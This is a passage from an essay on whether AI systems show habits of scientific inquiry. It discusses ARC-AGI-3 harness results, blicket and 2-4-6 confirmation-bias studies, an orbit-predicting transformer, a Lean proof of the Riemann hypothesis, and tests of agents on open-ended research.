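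OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning and summarise old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

For GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran both kinds of test. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on 55 private games at each setting for how much the model reasons:

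| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. The 99.9% is a separate measurement, taken under easier conditions than the March models were tested in. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that people widely compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% Sol scored on the private games using the standard harness.

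Oddly, the table shows that Astra did twice as well on the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model probably worked through the problem in its visible reply, which carries over to the next move. At low effort it would have worked in private and lost the result. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, but it fits OpenAI's account and would explain why reasoning effort made so little difference once the harness preserved everything.

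The adapter gives the model a memory but no advice about how to explore, unlike the harnesses that researchers had earlier designed around particular games. One of these, from Duke University, supplied a strategy that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra reached nearly 100% across 55 games without being given a strategy of that kind. A person who plays these games also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so the adapter score is a fair test of whether Astra can inquire. The standard score is a harder test, because the model must decide for itself what will be worth remembering.

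With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra was still more expensive than people. At its maximum setting on the standard harness, it cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

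### What Astra did in the games

In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did, and the order of its planned steps. In another test, where it could write and run programs, it built a small library for a maze game with guards. It started with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what appeared on the screen.

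This is empirical inquiry in a fairly full sense. Astra formed a model of the game, predicted what would happen, compared the prediction with the result and extended the model. Nobody told it to do this in a particular game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But he thought that programmers would have to build in the machinery for symbols, and Astra writes its symbols as text. If ordinary training produced that ability, the result supports his view that a general system needs symbolic models, but is evidence against his view that programmers must build in the machinery for them.

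But outsiders don't know what Astra's training contained. OpenAI might have rewarded the model for exploring thousands of similar games. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful. Such practice would still matter to the question of general intelligence, because a habit of inquiry learned from many puzzle games might not extend to laboratory work.

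Liew (2026) claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that trivial strategies work on all 25 public games, and that a single blind action is enough in ten of them. ARC Prize's own checks required that a million random steps beat no level after the first, which is hard to reconcile with Liew's claim unless his shortcuts mostly concern opening levels or software bugs. He accepts that the private games are a genuine test, so his criticism applies to OpenAI's July result, which used the public games, and not to Astra's scores.

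By late November several companies had models close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. It doesn't state which harness produced each score, so these figures shouldn't be set beside Astra's 62.7%. The same list shows how loosely exploring is tied to solving puzzles from examples, as in the first two ARC benchmarks:

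| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Sonnet and Inkling perform almost equally well when they are given all the evidence, but their performance differs greatly when they have to find it themselves. Different harnesses may explain some of the gap. If the rest is real, Sonnet's developers did something to it, intentionally or not, that Inkling's developers didn't do to theirs.

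The games are also simpler than most things worth investigating. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so one trial is enough to learn what a key does in that state. A scientist has to decide whether a surprising result might be a fluke and whether to repeat the experiment. Each game also has a definite goal, and the model doesn't have to work out whether one exists. ARC Prize itself says that meeting its standard, as Astra does, isn't proof of AGI.

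### Choosing a test that could fail

Psychologists have simpler ways to study how people test guesses, and researchers now use them on language models. One is the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when the right objects, called "blickets", are on it. In one version, two of four objects are blickets. Either one blicket is enough to light the machine (an OR rule) or it takes both (an AND rule). With six possible pairs and two possible rules, a learner starts with twelve hypotheses.

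If all twelve are equally likely, the expected information gain of the first test depends on how many objects go on the machine:

| Objects on the machine | Chance that it lights | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Two | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Three | 3/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Four | 1 | 0 bits |

A learner who starts with two objects and keeps choosing well never needs more than four tests. But if the machine follows an AND rule, a learner who assumes an OR rule and tests objects one at a time may conclude that there are no blickets, because no object lights the machine alone.

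Preschoolers readily infer AND rules when the evidence supports them, while adults tend to assume OR rules. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study found that agents built on language models have the same bias as adults, reliably working out OR rules but failing on AND rules. A 2022 study had found that agents trained by reinforcement or imitation could learn the causal arrangements they practised on but couldn't handle new ones. Among smaller language models, the larger ones do better, but they are still far from revising their hypotheses flexibly.

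Models may have picked up the bias from text written by adults, but comparing them with adults has become less straightforward. In most earlier studies, adults watched demonstrations that an experimenter had chosen. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) let adults design their own tests on a similar machine, and they did well on AND rules, using few tests that each revealed a lot. So adults seem to lose much of the bias once they can investigate for themselves. If a language model keeps it in the same situation, the fault more likely lies in how the model chooses or uses its tests, and not just in what it expected beforehand.

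The other classic task is Peter Wason's 2-4-6 game, from 1960. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and the player proposes other triples to find the rule. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12. The experimenter says yes, and they grow more confident. But the rule is only that the numbers increase. Trying 1, 2, 3, which their guess forbids, would have shown them they were wrong.

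*Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures confirmation bias in language models. In both the number game and a harder form of the blicket task, the model alternates for 45 turns between stating its current guess and proposing a test. The researchers then compare the number of tests that should fail if the model's guess is right with the number that should succeed. A model shows confirmation bias if it hardly ever proposes tests that should fail.

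The ratio is useful but needs careful interpretation, because a test that fits a guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If the rule were "single-digit even numbers going up by two", then 8, 10, 12 would get a no, and the player would learn that the guess was too broad. Trying to confirm a guess is a poor strategy mainly when the guess is too narrow, as it is in Wason's original game. *Failing to Falsify* partly addresses this by using a variety of rules.

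The older results come from models that companies have since replaced, and Astra clearly does form and correct hypotheses in its games. Still, the older results show why one benchmark is not enough to infer a general habit of inquiry. A model can revise its view of a maze when a guard appears in an unexpected place, because the game exposes the error. In Wason's task, players discover that a guess is wrong only if they try to disprove it.

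### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A different kind of study asks whether a network that predicts well has discovered why its predictions work. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used the history of astronomy as their model. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that it moved along an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force:

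F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Unlike the ellipse, this law also covers tides, falling apples and the pull of one planet on another.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits, and it became very good at predicting them. To test what it had learned, they gave it a small amount of data on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. If it had learned something like Newton's mechanics, it should have predicted the remaining forces correctly, because they follow from those mechanics. Its predictions were wrong, and when the researchers used software to find the formula that best matched them, they got a nonsensical law of force.

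This result challenges the argument that a network must learn the processes behind the data to predict well enough, because the network predicted orbits very accurately without learning the force law. Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that the training data didn't require the law, since a network can predict a planet's orbit by working out its ellipse. Gwern's version of the argument assumes data so varied that such shortcuts stop working. If the same network had also had to predict cannonballs, comets and tides, one law might have been easier to learn than many. The result shows that accuracy on a narrow range of data is no evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that prediction can never produce understanding.

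*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) takes up the question of why the transformer failed, noting that it did so even at the size of GPT-2 and with 20 billion tokens of data. It looks for the answer in inductive biases, meaning the expectations a network's design builds in before training. A little algebra shows how one such bias could help. If x is a planet's position along one axis, measured at equal intervals Δt, then

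next x ≈ 2 × current x − previous x + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose an object's last two positions were 10 and 12. With no force, the next would be 14. If it is 13.5 instead, acceleration accounts for the 0.5 difference. To predict the next position from only the last two, a network has to get the acceleration right, which is force divided by mass. If it has access to hundreds of past positions, it can trace an ellipse without dealing with forces. Limiting how far back the network looks builds in an expectation that what happens next depends on how things are now. This expectation is a kind of innate structure that a designer could supply, distinct from both knowledge of gravity and a habit of inquiry.

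The orbit experiment tests whether a network would have found Newton's law without being given it. A frontier language model will state the law correctly if asked, because its training data included books that contain it.

The transformer also learned only from the data it was given. It couldn't add a second planet to see what happened to the first, or collect data about a comet. Astronomers can't move planets either, so acting on the world isn't strictly necessary for this discovery. But they chose what to measure, and they applied what they found in the sky to objects they could drop and swing.

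### Problems with and without an owner

The most impressive achievement of any AI system by the end of 2026 is in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers equals zero.

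The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a statement from the next day, in which the two organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics said they had "full confidence" in the proof. Several independent programs had checked it. Others had confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the library's own statement of the hypothesis, since a flawless proof of a different statement would not settle the question. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that Alpöge claims a more general result, but the certificate covers only the classical hypothesis.

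Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude's part was more than retrieval, because there was no existing proof to retrieve.

The proof doesn't show that the system can do everything a mathematician does. Riemann posed the question, generations of mathematicians had agreed that it was important, and a person chose the direction. The system could also use Lean to check whether each step was valid. Byrnes could still reply that Claude needed only concepts that people already had. This proof is the hardest case for him so far, but nobody can say yet whether it refutes him. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, noted that no human fully understands the proof.

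In principle, someone could check whether Alpöge's Lean files contain new concepts. They build on the standard Lean library, so any idea missing from that library must appear in the files as a definition. Most of the definitions will be bookkeeping, but one that shortened thousands of later steps and that number theorists didn't recognise would be good evidence that Claude had formed a concept of its own. Someone would still have to determine whether the idea came from Claude or from Alpöge. That work will probably take mathematicians a long time.

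Results are much less impressive when the question is open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took two good AI papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet published, so the findings couldn't be in any training data. They gave AI agents the central question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The original authors graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers.

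The method cleverly replaces overworked anonymous reviewers with the people who know the question best, but someone who has spent months on a problem may undervalue an answer that looks different from their own. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which is weaker than the models that came out in the autumn. However, a check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. OpenAI says that model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem, so the difference isn't simply one of raw ability.

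The research questions lacked a precise statement of what would count as an answer, so an agent had to decide which experiment would be informative, notice when a result was uninteresting, and know when to give up on an approach. In the Riemann case, Alpöge and Lean had together done much of this. Even Kirgis and colleagues' agents didn't have to find a question, because they received one that experts had already judged worth several months of work.

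Inquiry therefore involves at least three abilities. The first is solving a precisely stated problem, which the best systems can now readily do, sometimes going beyond what any person has managed. The second is turning a vague question into informative experiments, which the agents of mid-2026 could not do in the only two cases tested this way. The third is choosing the question and inventing the concepts needed to ask it, which almost no one has measured. The proposal's habits of inquiry belong mostly to the second and third.

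### Holding back the discovery

One test would be to keep a famous discovery out of the training data. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The case suits the test because Einstein didn't need a new experiment. Some of the key evidence was already in print. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's law predicts. A model trained on everything published up to 1911 would have had this anomaly, much of the mathematics and Einstein's earlier papers.

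Such a test would resemble Byrnes's linear-algebra experiment, but the model would learn from what people knew at the time, so removing later material wouldn't leave an unnatural gap in its training data. However, old books reach the internet with modern introductions and footnotes, and a single stray paragraph could reveal the answer. The surviving text from before 1911 is also much smaller than a modern training set, so the model would be weaker in every way and might fail for that reason alone.

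Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models of this general kind. Their Ranke-4B, which has four billion weights, comes in several versions, one of which was trained on no text written after 1913. They built it so that historians could question a source with no knowledge of later events, not to make discoveries. It is also far too small for its failure to find relativity to be informative.

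The prompt would be the hardest part of the test to get right. A tester who asks whether gravity and acceleration might be the same thing has given away the idea Einstein called the happiest thought of his life. If she asks the model to explain Mercury's orbit, she has revealed which of many small anomalies matters. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained the same anomaly by proposing an unseen planet, a sensible guess because similar reasoning had led him to Neptune. A fair test would leave the model to identify what in the physics of 1911 needed explaining.
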